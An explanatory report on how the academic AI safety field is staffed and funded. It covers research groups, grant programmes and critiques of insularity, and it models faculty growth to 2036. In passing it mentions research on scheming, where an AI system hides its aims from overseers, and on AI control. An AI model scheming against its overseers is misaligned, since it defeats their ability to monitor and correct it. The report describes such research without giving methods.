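Several of the best-known groups are led by people who switched fields. Stuart Russell was already a prominent AI professor at Berkeley when he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI there in 2016. Max Tegmark was a cosmologist at MIT before his group took up interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. Stanford's *Our People* lists three faculty directors of the university's AI safety centre. One is a computer scientist, and the other two are professors of aeronautics and astronautics, where engineers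 have long had to show that software will not cause a crash.

Other leaders were new hires. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a former doctoral student of Russell's, started a group at MIT in 2021. David Krueger joined the faculty at Cambridge and has since moved to the University of Montreal. Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard's Kempner Institute, is about to become a professor at Boston University. None of them appears to have been hired into a chair endowed for AI safety.

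Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes Krueger as saying that most academics thought alignment was "very fringe" until quite recently. Saphra compares academics' suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. She now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" and says universities have no shortage of students who want to work on it.

There is no count of AI safety PhDs. The best clue is a table in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which lists 15 active groups led by professors, with 126 people in total. If everyone except the leaders were a doctoral student and took seven years to finish, these groups would produce about 16 PhDs a year. Their true number is lower because some of the 126 are postdocs or staff, but other professors on the two lists also train students. The four security centres of the 1990s produced about three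 PhDs a year.

### What the money can buy

The first large federal programme was *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), for which the NSF promised $20 million over two years. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave $5 million towards it. The programme was larger per year than the NSF's fairness programme with Amazon, but about a tenth the size of the NSF's security programme.

In the first round, the NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects, only two of which dealt mainly with generative AI. Most of the others were about robots, self-driving cars, power grids or methods for such systems. This was because the rules required every applicant to define safety precisely and then show, by experiment or proof, that a system met the definition. That is much easier for a car that must not hit anything than for a chatbot that must not deceive anyone. The rules also excluded research on defending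 systems against adversaries. The last deadline was in January 2024, and the NSF has since archived the programme. Its longest grants will probably end in 2028.

The AI Forge programme began in 2026. According to DARPA's *AI Forge*, the agency set it up with the NSF to support university research on interpretability, resistance to attack and AI control, which means limiting the harm a model could do even if it tried. The rules are in *About AI Forge*, published by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website.

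| | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | AI Forge |
|---|---|---|
| Calls for proposals | 2023 and 2024 | About every six months from 2026 |
| Largest award | $1.5 million | $1.5 million in the first cycle |
| Length | Up to four years | 12 months |
| Limit on proposals | One per researcher at each deadline | One per university in each cycle |

AI Forge could help professors switch fields, because it pays part of their salary and lets them buy time away from teaching. In 2005, the President's Information Technology Advisory Committee asked for similar support in security, in the form of paid sabbaticals. AI Forge is much less useful for training a doctoral student, which would take about seven awards in a row. It also requires the lead researcher to be a US citizen or permanent resident, which rules out a new professor on a work visa.

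AI Forge's forum has 129 member institutions. The programme exists to serve national security, and military money narrowed early research on computer security. That won't necessarily happen here, because AI Forge's three subjects matter well beyond the military, but the sponsors choose the specific challenges.

Private money is more plentiful. Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into groups working on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer, a publication whose main funder is Coefficient. The recipients include universities, nonprofits and individual researchers, but Transformer does not say how much each kind received. The Future of Life Institute funds doctoral and postdoctoral fellowships. Schmidt Sciences, the UK AI Security Institute and Canada's AI safety programme also support academics, mainly through project grants.

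The project grants and fellowships do not create permanent posts, and it is unclear whether any of Coefficient's money has endowed a chair. At $5 million each, $205 million would endow 41 chairs, a large addition to a field of about 100 professors, though it would not pay for the new professors' students or computers.

### Why the field grew outside universities

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, began in 2000, when hardly any academics took AI safety seriously. DeepMind and OpenAI later gave safety researchers more time and computing power than a university could. Other nonprofits followed, including Redwood Research and Apollo Research, for people who wanted to avoid both a company's commercial pressure and a university's slow pace. Federal agencies had little interest in alignment, so the nonprofits turned to private donors, who did not require a professor to lead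 the work.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety by 2025, only 131 of them in university groups. The total is rough because the author made "an intuitive guess" for each organisation after looking at websites, LinkedIn pages and research output. One reader thought Google DeepMind had more than 40 safety researchers, not the 30 listed. The university figure is probably too low as well, since only about a dozen of the Future of Life Institute's 64 faculty members have a group in the table.

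The analysis also estimates that the number of technical researchers has grown by 21 per cent a year. That figure is probably too low, because the calculation counts each organisation's 2025 staff from the year it was founded. For instance, it counts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010.

Training has moved outside universities too. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites an estimate that about 2,000 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026. That is about half the number of computing doctorates that US universities awarded in 2023. Applications to MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, have risen about twentyfold in three years. Transformer reports that MATS is now almost as hard to get into as Harvard.

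Security and fairness had nothing like these fellowships. Spafford's graduates went to companies after their doctorates, whereas an AI safety researcher can go from a fellowship of a few months to a full-time research job without starting a doctorate. This lets the field grow quickly, but a fellow who later wants to become a professor will usually still need a doctorate.

### Did this cost the field scrutiny and breadth?

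According to Transformer, a small circle of donors pays for much of the research and training in AI safety. Most of these donors are connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money. Funders, nonprofit staff and company researchers often share offices, friends and homes in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. They can exchange results quickly because they trust one another, but they have less contact with people who might question their assumptions.

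Transformer quotes a group of researchers who compare studies of scheming, where an AI system hides its aims from its overseers, to research from about 50 years ago on teaching language to apes. Scientists in that field hoped for impressive results and read too much into the animals' behaviour. Most papers on scheming come from a small, overlapping set of authors who expect very powerful AI soon. That is a reason to check their results, but only repeated experiments could show whether they are wrong.

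Critics also say the research is too narrow. Specialists in language processing say that newcomers to interpretability ignore the academic literature and reinvent its methods. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blames the popularity of one kind of interpretability on Anthropic's leaders and on grantmakers. But Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that some academics took up interpretability because students needed advisers and funders needed people to give grants to. Critics of fairness research had described the same incentive when the funders were technology companies.

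Academic publishing has not prevented narrowness either. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examined papers from 12 major conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found a split between AI safety and AI ethics researchers. The study left out preprints and workshops, so it measured the split among people who publish in academic venues. Moving more safety research into those venues would not by itself get the two groups to work together.

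Company and university researchers also write AI preprints together less often than they would if authors chose one another at random. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) found that, after correcting for missing affiliations, the rate was typically between 33 and 47 per cent of the random one. Researchers in any field tend to write with colleagues at their own institution, so the low rate alone does not prove that anything is wrong. The study also covers AI in general, not safety in particular.

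The missing scrutiny may matter most inside companies. A former OpenAI employee told the publication Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through research for anything unflattering, and that researchers avoided projects they thought would not be approved. Another former researcher there said the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its dangers. Tenured professors do not need anyone's permission to publish. The two accounts of OpenAI are anonymous, and they describe only one company.

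### Do academic careers suit the work?

Many safety researchers think universities are too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, points out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that a newer model may be out by then. Someone who expects AI to surpass people within two years also has little reason to start a seven-year doctorate or spend months polishing an article for a tenure file.

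Peer review may not be worth the wait. Reviewers in machine learning are unpaid and overworked, and so many have used ChatGPT to write their reviews that ICML, a leading conference, issued a statement condemning the practice. On LessWrong, an online forum, a researcher can get detailed comments within a day. But Krueger has warned that some established academics have a very low opinion of the forum, so they may never see a good result posted only there. When he asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual venues, a common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

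The gap in resources is harder to dispute. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips used for AI, and hundreds of millions of dollars. The NSF's entire $20 million programme could not have paid for one such training run. The average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff.

Most safety experiments do not involve training a new model from scratch. Schreiber and Goldstein, for example, studied insecure code by giving further training to models that anyone could download. But the bad behaviour was consistent only in two very large models, so a group that could afford only small ones would probably have concluded that the problem hardly existed.

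University researchers also have limited access to companies' models. They can usually send questions to a model, but they cannot inspect its internal calculations or change its training. Krueger says many researchers therefore feel they have to work in industry, although some company employees report having little more access than academics. AI Forge offers cloud computing and credits for using leading models, on top of the $1.5 million limit. The credits would let a professor run many more tests, but not necessarily look inside a closed model.

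Universities seem best suited to questions that will still matter after several new models have come out, such as how to tell whether a test for deception works. They are badly placed to check a model in the weeks before its release. A department could reduce this mismatch by giving tenure credit for software, datasets and evaluations as well as papers. Spafford wanted something similar for practical security work in the 1990s.

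### Who is moving between companies and universities?

Some professors have gone to work for AI companies. Samuel Bowman's alignment group at New York University closed in 2024, and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists him as the head of a safety team at Anthropic. The same review credits Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor, with work at Google DeepMind. Both are still on the Future of Life Institute's faculty list, which therefore overstates how many people are available to teach and advise students.

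In 2026 some company researchers left in protest. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned in September and that key staff who stayed at Anthropic publicly supported his warning. Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier, and said in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that he would join METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems.

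On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer at the University of Montreal, asked safety-minded staff at frontier AI companies to follow those who had left. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) argued that safety teams were not slowing a dangerous race, partly because their work could conflict with the companies' main goal of releasing the next model. Bengio acknowledged that people inside had far more information and resources than the public. A safety researcher who stays may catch a dangerous flaw that outsiders could not have found. But the researcher's presence may also reassure the public about a company that would have released its next model anyway.

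Bengio himself switched fields after ChatGPT came out, to work on reducing AI's risks, but to build a large research group he founded a nonprofit, LawZero. Canada and Germany committed their $200 million to LawZero, ten times what the NSF's first safety programme promised to universities. Bengio also had a stake in how readers answered his appeal, since he told them that LawZero and groups like it needed "people like you".

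A few well-known cases cannot show how many people are moving in either direction. In 2022, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, questioned whether companies' recruitment of professors explained the shortage of AI teachers. Still, someone leaving a company in 2026 has clear reasons to choose a nonprofit over a university. A nonprofit can hire them within weeks, while a university department usually advertises in autumn for a job that starts the following year. The department will also want to see publications, and a researcher whose employer blocked their best papers may have few to show.

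## How fast could AI safety's faculty grow on a similar path?

AI safety's faculty could roughly double by 2036 if established professors keep switching to the subject. It might triple if they switched as fast as other professors seem to have switched to computer security around 2000. If the field relied only on its own PhDs for new faculty, it would grow slowly or shrink. These results come from a simple model with illustrative assumptions, so they are not forecasts, but they show which assumptions matter most.

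### A model of faculty growth

Each year a field loses some professors, hires some new PhDs and attracts some professors from other fields:

next year's faculty = this year's faculty × (1 − loss rate) + new PhDs hired + switchers

The number of new PhDs hired depends on how many professors were there to admit those students several years earlier:

new PhDs hired = earlier faculty × doctorates per professor per year × share who become professors

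Suppose a field has 100 professors, roughly AI safety's present number worldwide, and ignore the delay for now. The field loses 4 professors a year. Each professor produces 0.45 PhD graduates a year, or 45 across the field. If 10 per cent of those graduates become professors in the field, it hires 4.5 people a year and grows by 0.5. If 20 per cent do, it hires 9 and grows by 5. If ten professors a year also switch into the field, it grows by 10.5 a year in the first case and 15 in the second.

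Without switchers, growth is the small difference between hires and losses. The field stays the same size when the share of PhDs who become professors equals the loss rate divided by the number of doctorates per professor. Here that is 0.04/0.45, or about 9 per cent.

### Where the numbers come from

The rate of 0.45 PhDs per professor per year comes from the median department in the 2025 Taulbee Survey, according to CRA's *Doctoral Programs*. Over a 20-year career, that makes nine PhDs, close to the eight that Roy and colleagues found in engineering. The rate may be too low for the best-known AI safety groups, some of which have many students. It is too high for the field's many new assistant professors, who have no students ready to graduate.

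The 4 per cent loss rate is consistent with the same survey. CRA reports that 109 departments lost 267 faculty members in 2025. Of these, 101 moved to other universities, where they could continue the same research. The other 166 amount to about 1.5 per department. Departments in CRA's long-term sample averaged 37 tenured and tenure-track professors, so the loss rate is about 4 per cent, or somewhat less if the departments counted teaching staff among their losses.

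The share of PhDs who become professors is harder to estimate. In National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Computer and information sciences research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans by sex*, 56.5 per cent of the people who earned US computing doctorates in 2024 and reported their plans had a definite job. Of those jobs, 30.3 per cent were in academia, and 61.4 per cent of the academic jobs were on the tenure track. Multiplying these shares implies that 10.5 per cent of those who reported their plans had a definite tenure-track job.

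Another 19.6 per cent were going to postdoctoral posts. Roy and colleagues cite a finding that about a third of postdocs in the physical sciences and engineering get a tenure-track job within five or six years of their doctorate. If the same is true in computing, the total rises to about 17 per cent. The National Science Board's *Employed SEH doctorate recipients holding tenured and tenure-track appointments at academic institutions* (2018) gives a higher figure for 2015, when 20.8 per cent of people less than three years out of a computing doctorate held tenured or tenure-track posts.

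Many of these jobs, however, are at universities that award no computing doctorates, so the people in them cannot train new PhDs. The departments in the Taulbee Survey awarded 2,198 doctorates in 2025 and filled 303 assistant professor posts. Where CRA knew the new professors' previous position, 38 per cent came from postdoctoral posts, 17 per cent came straight from a PhD, and most of the others moved from another university. So new PhDs and postdocs took about 167 of the posts, equal to 7 or 8 per cent of the number of doctorates awarded. The comparison is rough, because some of the people hired had trained abroad or in other disciplines, but the figure is below the 9 per cent a field needs to keep its size. At that rate, an average field in computing would slowly lose the professors who can train PhDs, unless people joined it from elsewhere.

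### Adding the delay

New doctoral students take years to reach the job market. The National Academies expect a rise in 2024 admissions to produce more doctorates around 2029 or 2030. The median time from starting graduate school to earning a doctorate is seven years, and a postdoc adds at least another year or so. The calculation below uses seven years.

The calculation also needs the number of professors in past years. Nobody has counted how many AI safety professors there were in 2019, so suppose there were 50 and that the number rose steadily to 100 in 2026. The PhDs who finish this year started when there were 50 professors, so there are 22.5 of them instead of 45. If 10 per cent become professors, the field gains about two and loses four, so it shrinks by about two. If 20 per cent do, it gains 4.5 and loses four, so it grows by half a professor.

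| Share of PhDs who become professors | Switchers a year | 2036, no delay | 2029, with delay | 2036, with delay | 2036, with delay and 8% losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 105 | 96 | 97 | 69 |
| 20% | 0 | 163 | 103 | 129 | 96 |
| 10% | 10 | 207 | 125 | 182 | 141 |
| 20% | 10 | 289 | 132 | 215 | 169 |

With the delay and 4 per cent losses, ten switchers a year add about 85 professors by 2036. Doubling the share of PhDs who become professors adds only 31 to 33. Almost all of the 85 are switchers, and no more than about three are their former students, because a student admitted in 2027 finishes in 2034.

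The model is too strict about how soon a new field can produce its first PhDs. A professor who switches into the field may bring doctoral students who are already halfway through, and students elsewhere can change topic before they finish, as several early fairness researchers did. A field close to machine learning can therefore get its first PhDs in three or four years instead of seven.

### Is ten switchers a year realistic?

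Security offers a rough check. Suppose the field grew from 60 American academics in 1997 to 250 in 2005, matching the two estimates given earlier. If 4 per cent left each year, it would have needed about 30 new people a year. By the highest estimates, universities then produced 30 to 50 security PhDs a year. If a fifth of them became professors, they would account for 6 to 10 of the new people. Either the other 20 or more a year came from other fields or from abroad, or the two counts used different definitions.

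If 20 professors a year switched to AI safety, the field would reach 250 professors in 2034 or 2035, and between 267 and 301 in 2036. The comparison slightly favors AI safety, because its figure of 100 covers the whole world, while the security counts covered only the United States.

We assumed that AI safety grew from 50 to 100 professors, which means it gained about ten a year from all sources. Adding ten switchers a year on top of new PhDs would be only somewhat faster. The subject is also much more fashionable than it was in 2019.

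Scientists change topic quickly when something dramatic happens. *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science* (2021) found that researchers in every field moved far from their earlier work to study COVID-19, and that the further they moved, the less impact their new work had. The later version of the study, *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025), found the same penalty across fields, career stages and kinds of funding. A machine learning professor who starts testing language models for deception stays fairly close to their earlier work, but a cosmologist who does the same may need several years to produce work that specialists take seriously.

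### Losses to AI companies

The least certain input for AI safety is probably the loss rate. In 2025, only 20 of the 267 departures that CRA recorded were to jobs outside academia. This suggests that companies were taking very few computing professors overall, but AI researchers have had much better offers than most. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) followed 42,000 AI researchers through US employment records and found that the top 1 per cent of publishing scientists in industry now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, five times the gap in 2001.

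Researchers under 40 were about six times as likely to leave universities as older colleagues, and about 70 per cent of those who left were still in companies five years later, according to a summary of the study in 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026). Losing young researchers is a particular problem for AI safety, since many of its professors do not yet have tenure. People who leave also publish 65 per cent fewer papers a year on average, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need*.

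Departures seem to have sped up in 2026. In July, Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois joined Meta, according to 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, which draws on reporting by The Information. The Berkeley professor Joey Gonzalez expected most colleagues on leave at AI companies to stay there. He said it would be very hard to give up a company's resources and return to working with graduate students who have little equipment. The Taulbee figures for 2025 predate these departures, and they may miss people who are officially on leave.

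In the model, if a field loses 8 per cent of its professors a year instead of 4 and has no switchers, it shrinks to 69 professors by 2036 when 10 per cent of its PhDs become professors, and to 96 when 20 per cent do. With ten switchers it still grows, to between 141 and 169. Halving the loss rate from 8 to 4 per cent saves four professors a year in a field of 100, about as many as doubling the share of PhDs who become professors would add. Salaries are only part of the reason professors leave. Anca Dragan said she went to Google DeepMind for the data, computing power and budget that research on the safety of leading models requires. A funder who paid for computing time at universities might keep some professors from leaving, probably for less than it costs to replace them.

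### The job market in 2025

The model assumes that departments will create or free up enough posts, but the current market is not encouraging. In the 89 departments that CRA follows from year to year, the number of assistant professors fell by 6.6 per cent in 2025, to 1,100, while associate professors fell by 1.1 per cent and full professors by 5.4 per cent. It was the first year since 2020 in which all three ranks shrank. There were still 20 per cent more assistant professors than in 2020, so the fall follows a period of rapid hiring.

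Departments told CRA they expected to have 11.5 per cent more assistant professors within a year. That looks optimistic, given that they advertised a third fewer tenure-track posts for 2026 than for 2024.

Departments also had trouble filling posts. Of 388 searches for assistant professors, 303 succeeded, or 78 per cent. Refused offers were the main reason departments gave for unfilled posts of all kinds. Pay probably explains some of the refusals. According to the National Academies, the median salary for computing researchers in 2023 was $170,000 in industry and $110,000 for nine months in academia. The gap gives a small field an opening, because a department whose offers have been refused will value a good candidate who wants to be a professor. AI safety also needs few posts. In the model without delay, its roughly 65 professors in the United States and Canada would supply three to six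 new professors a year, equal to about 1 per cent of the searches that departments ran in 2025.

So the total number of vacancies need not stop AI safety from growing. Getting departments to choose it over other subjects is harder, and as student numbers fall, they will look more closely at what a new professor can teach. A department that hires in AI safety will probably want someone who can also teach ordinary machine learning.

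New enrolments in computer science doctorates also fell by 15 per cent in 2025, in the 63 departments with complete CRA records. Applications from abroad rose from 15,469 in 2022 to 29,071 in 2025, so a lack of applicants can't explain the fall. Uncertainty over grants and visas may have contributed. If enrolments stayed this low, the number of doctorates awarded each year per professor would fall from 0.45 to about 0.38 by the early 2030s. If 10 per cent of those graduates joined the faculty, every 100 professors would then produce 3.8 new colleagues a year, slightly fewer than the four they lose.

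Graduates are plentiful for now. The same departments awarded a record 1,351 doctorates in computer science in 2025, 16 per cent more than the year before, because the large classes that started in 2020 to 2022 were finishing. CRA thinks this may be close to the peak. If so, a funder who wanted departments to hire AI safety researchers would find more candidates in the next two or three years than later.

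Departments can also hire quickly in a subject they want to cover. *Universities Are on an AI Philosopher Hiring Spree* (Palmer, 2026) describes rapidly growing demand for philosophers of AI, while the job market for most other humanities scholars may be worse than ever. Some of these philosophers will work on AI safety, but the Taulbee Survey will not count them.

### Four ways to spend $20 million

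A funder could try to raise any of the model's inputs. Suppose it has $20 million, the amount the NSF promised for its first AI safety programme. It could pay professors to switch to AI safety, endow posts, support doctoral students or start an institute. The table uses assumed costs of $80,000 a year for a doctoral student, $400,000 a year for an institute researcher, including computing, and, as before, $5 million for an endowed chair.

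| Use of the money | What $20 million might buy | Delay | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying professors to switch | 5 to 13 professors who change part of their research | Months to a year | Often four or five years |
| Endowed posts | 4 permanent professors | One to three years | Decades |
| Doctoral fellowships | About 36 PhDs, of whom 4 to 7 become professors | Seven years or more | A career, if they stay in the field |
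| A new institute | 10 researchers for five years | One to two years | Until the grant ends, unless a government takes over |

**Switching** is the fastest option, but it may cost more than it seems. *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019) estimated how much grant money would persuade biomedical scientists to change direction, based on how much each National Institutes of Health competition offered, how close its topic was to each scientist's earlier work, and who chose to apply. A scientist would have to expect about $4 million to change direction by 30 per cent, which is a common amount. At that price, $20 million would move five people. The same money would fund 13 awards of $1.5 million, the largest AI Forge offers, but each award lasts only a year.

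Those biomedical grants changed what the winners published, compared with people whose equally good proposals missed out because of unrelated budget limits. The effect faded after four to five years. If AI safety gained ten paid switchers a year and each left after five years, it would never have more than 50 at a time. This differs greatly from the table of results above, where switchers stay as long as anyone else.

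A funder can lower the cost by starting with neighbouring fields. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports Myers's finding that a topic's closeness to scientists' existing work affected whether they applied for a grant much more than the money on offer did. Being in the top 1 per cent for similarity had about 100 times as much effect as being at the 80th percentile. For AI safety, this suggests starting with professors of machine learning, security and software verification. Some of them would switch without being paid, so part of the money would be wasted. But Myers also found that targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may have more than covered the extra cost.

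**Endowed posts** take longer and cost more per person, but the professor does not need a new grant to keep the job. If a university recruits a well-known AI safety professor from elsewhere, the field gains a professor only if the old department hires another. A post for an assistant professor is more likely to add someone new, but about a third of new assistant professors in 2025 came from other universities, so the funder could still be paying for a move. Naming AI safety in the terms of the gift also matters, as the broadly worded posts at MIT showed.

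**Doctoral fellowships** take the longest. They could follow the forgivable loans that Congress authorised in 2002 for future security professors. In the model, $20 million of fellowships produces four to seven professors if the usual 10 to 20 per cent of PhDs become professors. If tying the money to becoming a professor raised that share to 30 per cent, the fellowships would produce eleven, more than twice as many as the endowment. But they would not create any posts for these graduates, and the National Academies warn that training too many PhDs can lead to longer postdocs and lower pay.

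Another drawback of a fellowship that brings in students from other disciplines is that they may take longer to graduate. Xiang and colleagues found that students who made a change of discipline of average size graduated at a rate about 11 per cent lower at any given time than students who stayed in theirs. They published just as many early papers, which were cited just as often, so those who finish should have records at least as good to show a hiring committee.

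**A new institute** can recruit people whom universities find hard to hire, such as company researchers with few publications. Hardly anyone returns to the tenure track from industry. In 2025, 13 per cent of the new faculty and postdocs in CRA's survey came from companies, and most of them took teaching posts or other jobs off the tenure track. But ten researchers at an institute add no professors to the model unless a department appoints some of them. CISPA in Germany avoided this problem with permanent public money and its own tenure track, but copying that would cost far more than $20 million.

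A funder who wants the most AI safety professors in 2036 would probably do best to combine the first two options. Grants could draw established professors into the field now, and endowed posts could go to any of their students and postdocs who are ready to be hired. Endowed posts and fellowships look much less useful if the next three years matter most.

### What if powerful AI comes first?

Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon'*, reports that in October 2026 Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years, or by around the end of 2029. By AGI he means a system with human-level abilities across a broad range of mental tasks. Hassabis runs a company that is trying to build such a system, so he knows more about its progress than most people but also has reasons to sound confident.

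A student who starts a doctorate in autumn 2027 would finish in 2034, about five years after Hassabis's latest date. If he is right, new doctoral fellowships will produce no professors before AI reaches that level. In the model, doubling the share of PhDs who become professors adds seven professors by 2029, and ten switchers a year add 29. Even 29 is small compared with the hundreds of researchers who already work on safety in companies and nonprofits.

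AI that does research would further weaken the case for professors. Hassabis expects AGI to transform science first, especially physics. If AI systems can also design safety experiments, run them and write up the results, then money for computing may produce more research than money for people. Universities would be poorly placed to take part, since companies have the best models and most of the computers. A company might use thousands of AI systems to study a new model in less time than a professor takes to apply for a grant.

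The main reply is that besides producing papers, professors advise governments, train people for other jobs and check companies' claims. Spafford's 1997 testimony to Congress, for example, drew on experience that few other people had. If AI advances as fast as Hassabis expects, governments will need such advice more urgently, and they will have to get it from people who are already experts.

Training matters even if very few students become professors. In the model, 100 professors produce 45 PhDs a year, 36 to 40 of whom don't become professors. Most of those would probably join companies, as other computing graduates do, and some would work on safety there. Governments took only 2.4 per cent of the new computing PhDs with definite jobs in 2024, and at that rate they would hire fewer than one of these graduates a year. Shorter courses for officials and engineers might do more good within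 three years than doctorates.

The point about checking companies' claims is the strongest part of the reply, because checking depends on who does the work as well as on how much gets done. If a company's own AI tests its next model and reports that the model is safe, someone outside the company has to decide whether to believe the report. That person needs to understand the tests and be free to publish an unwelcome conclusion. Tenure protects professors well, but they usually have less access to the model than nonprofit evaluators who have an agreement with the company.

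Companies are also hiring the people who could do this checking. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reports that, minutes after winning the Fields Medal in July 2026, the University of Toronto mathematician Jacob Tsimerman said he was joining OpenAI's safety division. Since May, Google and Anthropic had hired three leading economics professors who study AI's effect on jobs, and some observers worried that company backing would distort their research. Each hire may help the company make better decisions, but it leaves one fewer independent expert.

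This reply is a much stronger argument for professors who can start now than for people who would be appointed in 2034. The case for those later professors depends on the forecast being wrong, or on universities still needing human experts after AGI arrives. Both are plausible. As recently as June 2026 Hassabis expected AGI in three to five years, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). A forecast that moved so quickly could move back, and a longer wait would give today's students time to finish. A funder that takes both the shorter and the longer wait seriously could spend most of its money on switchers and computing time, and keep some for students and permanent posts. If it delayed funding students and permanent posts until the forecast had clearly failed, say in 2030, the first new PhDs would not graduate until about 2037.
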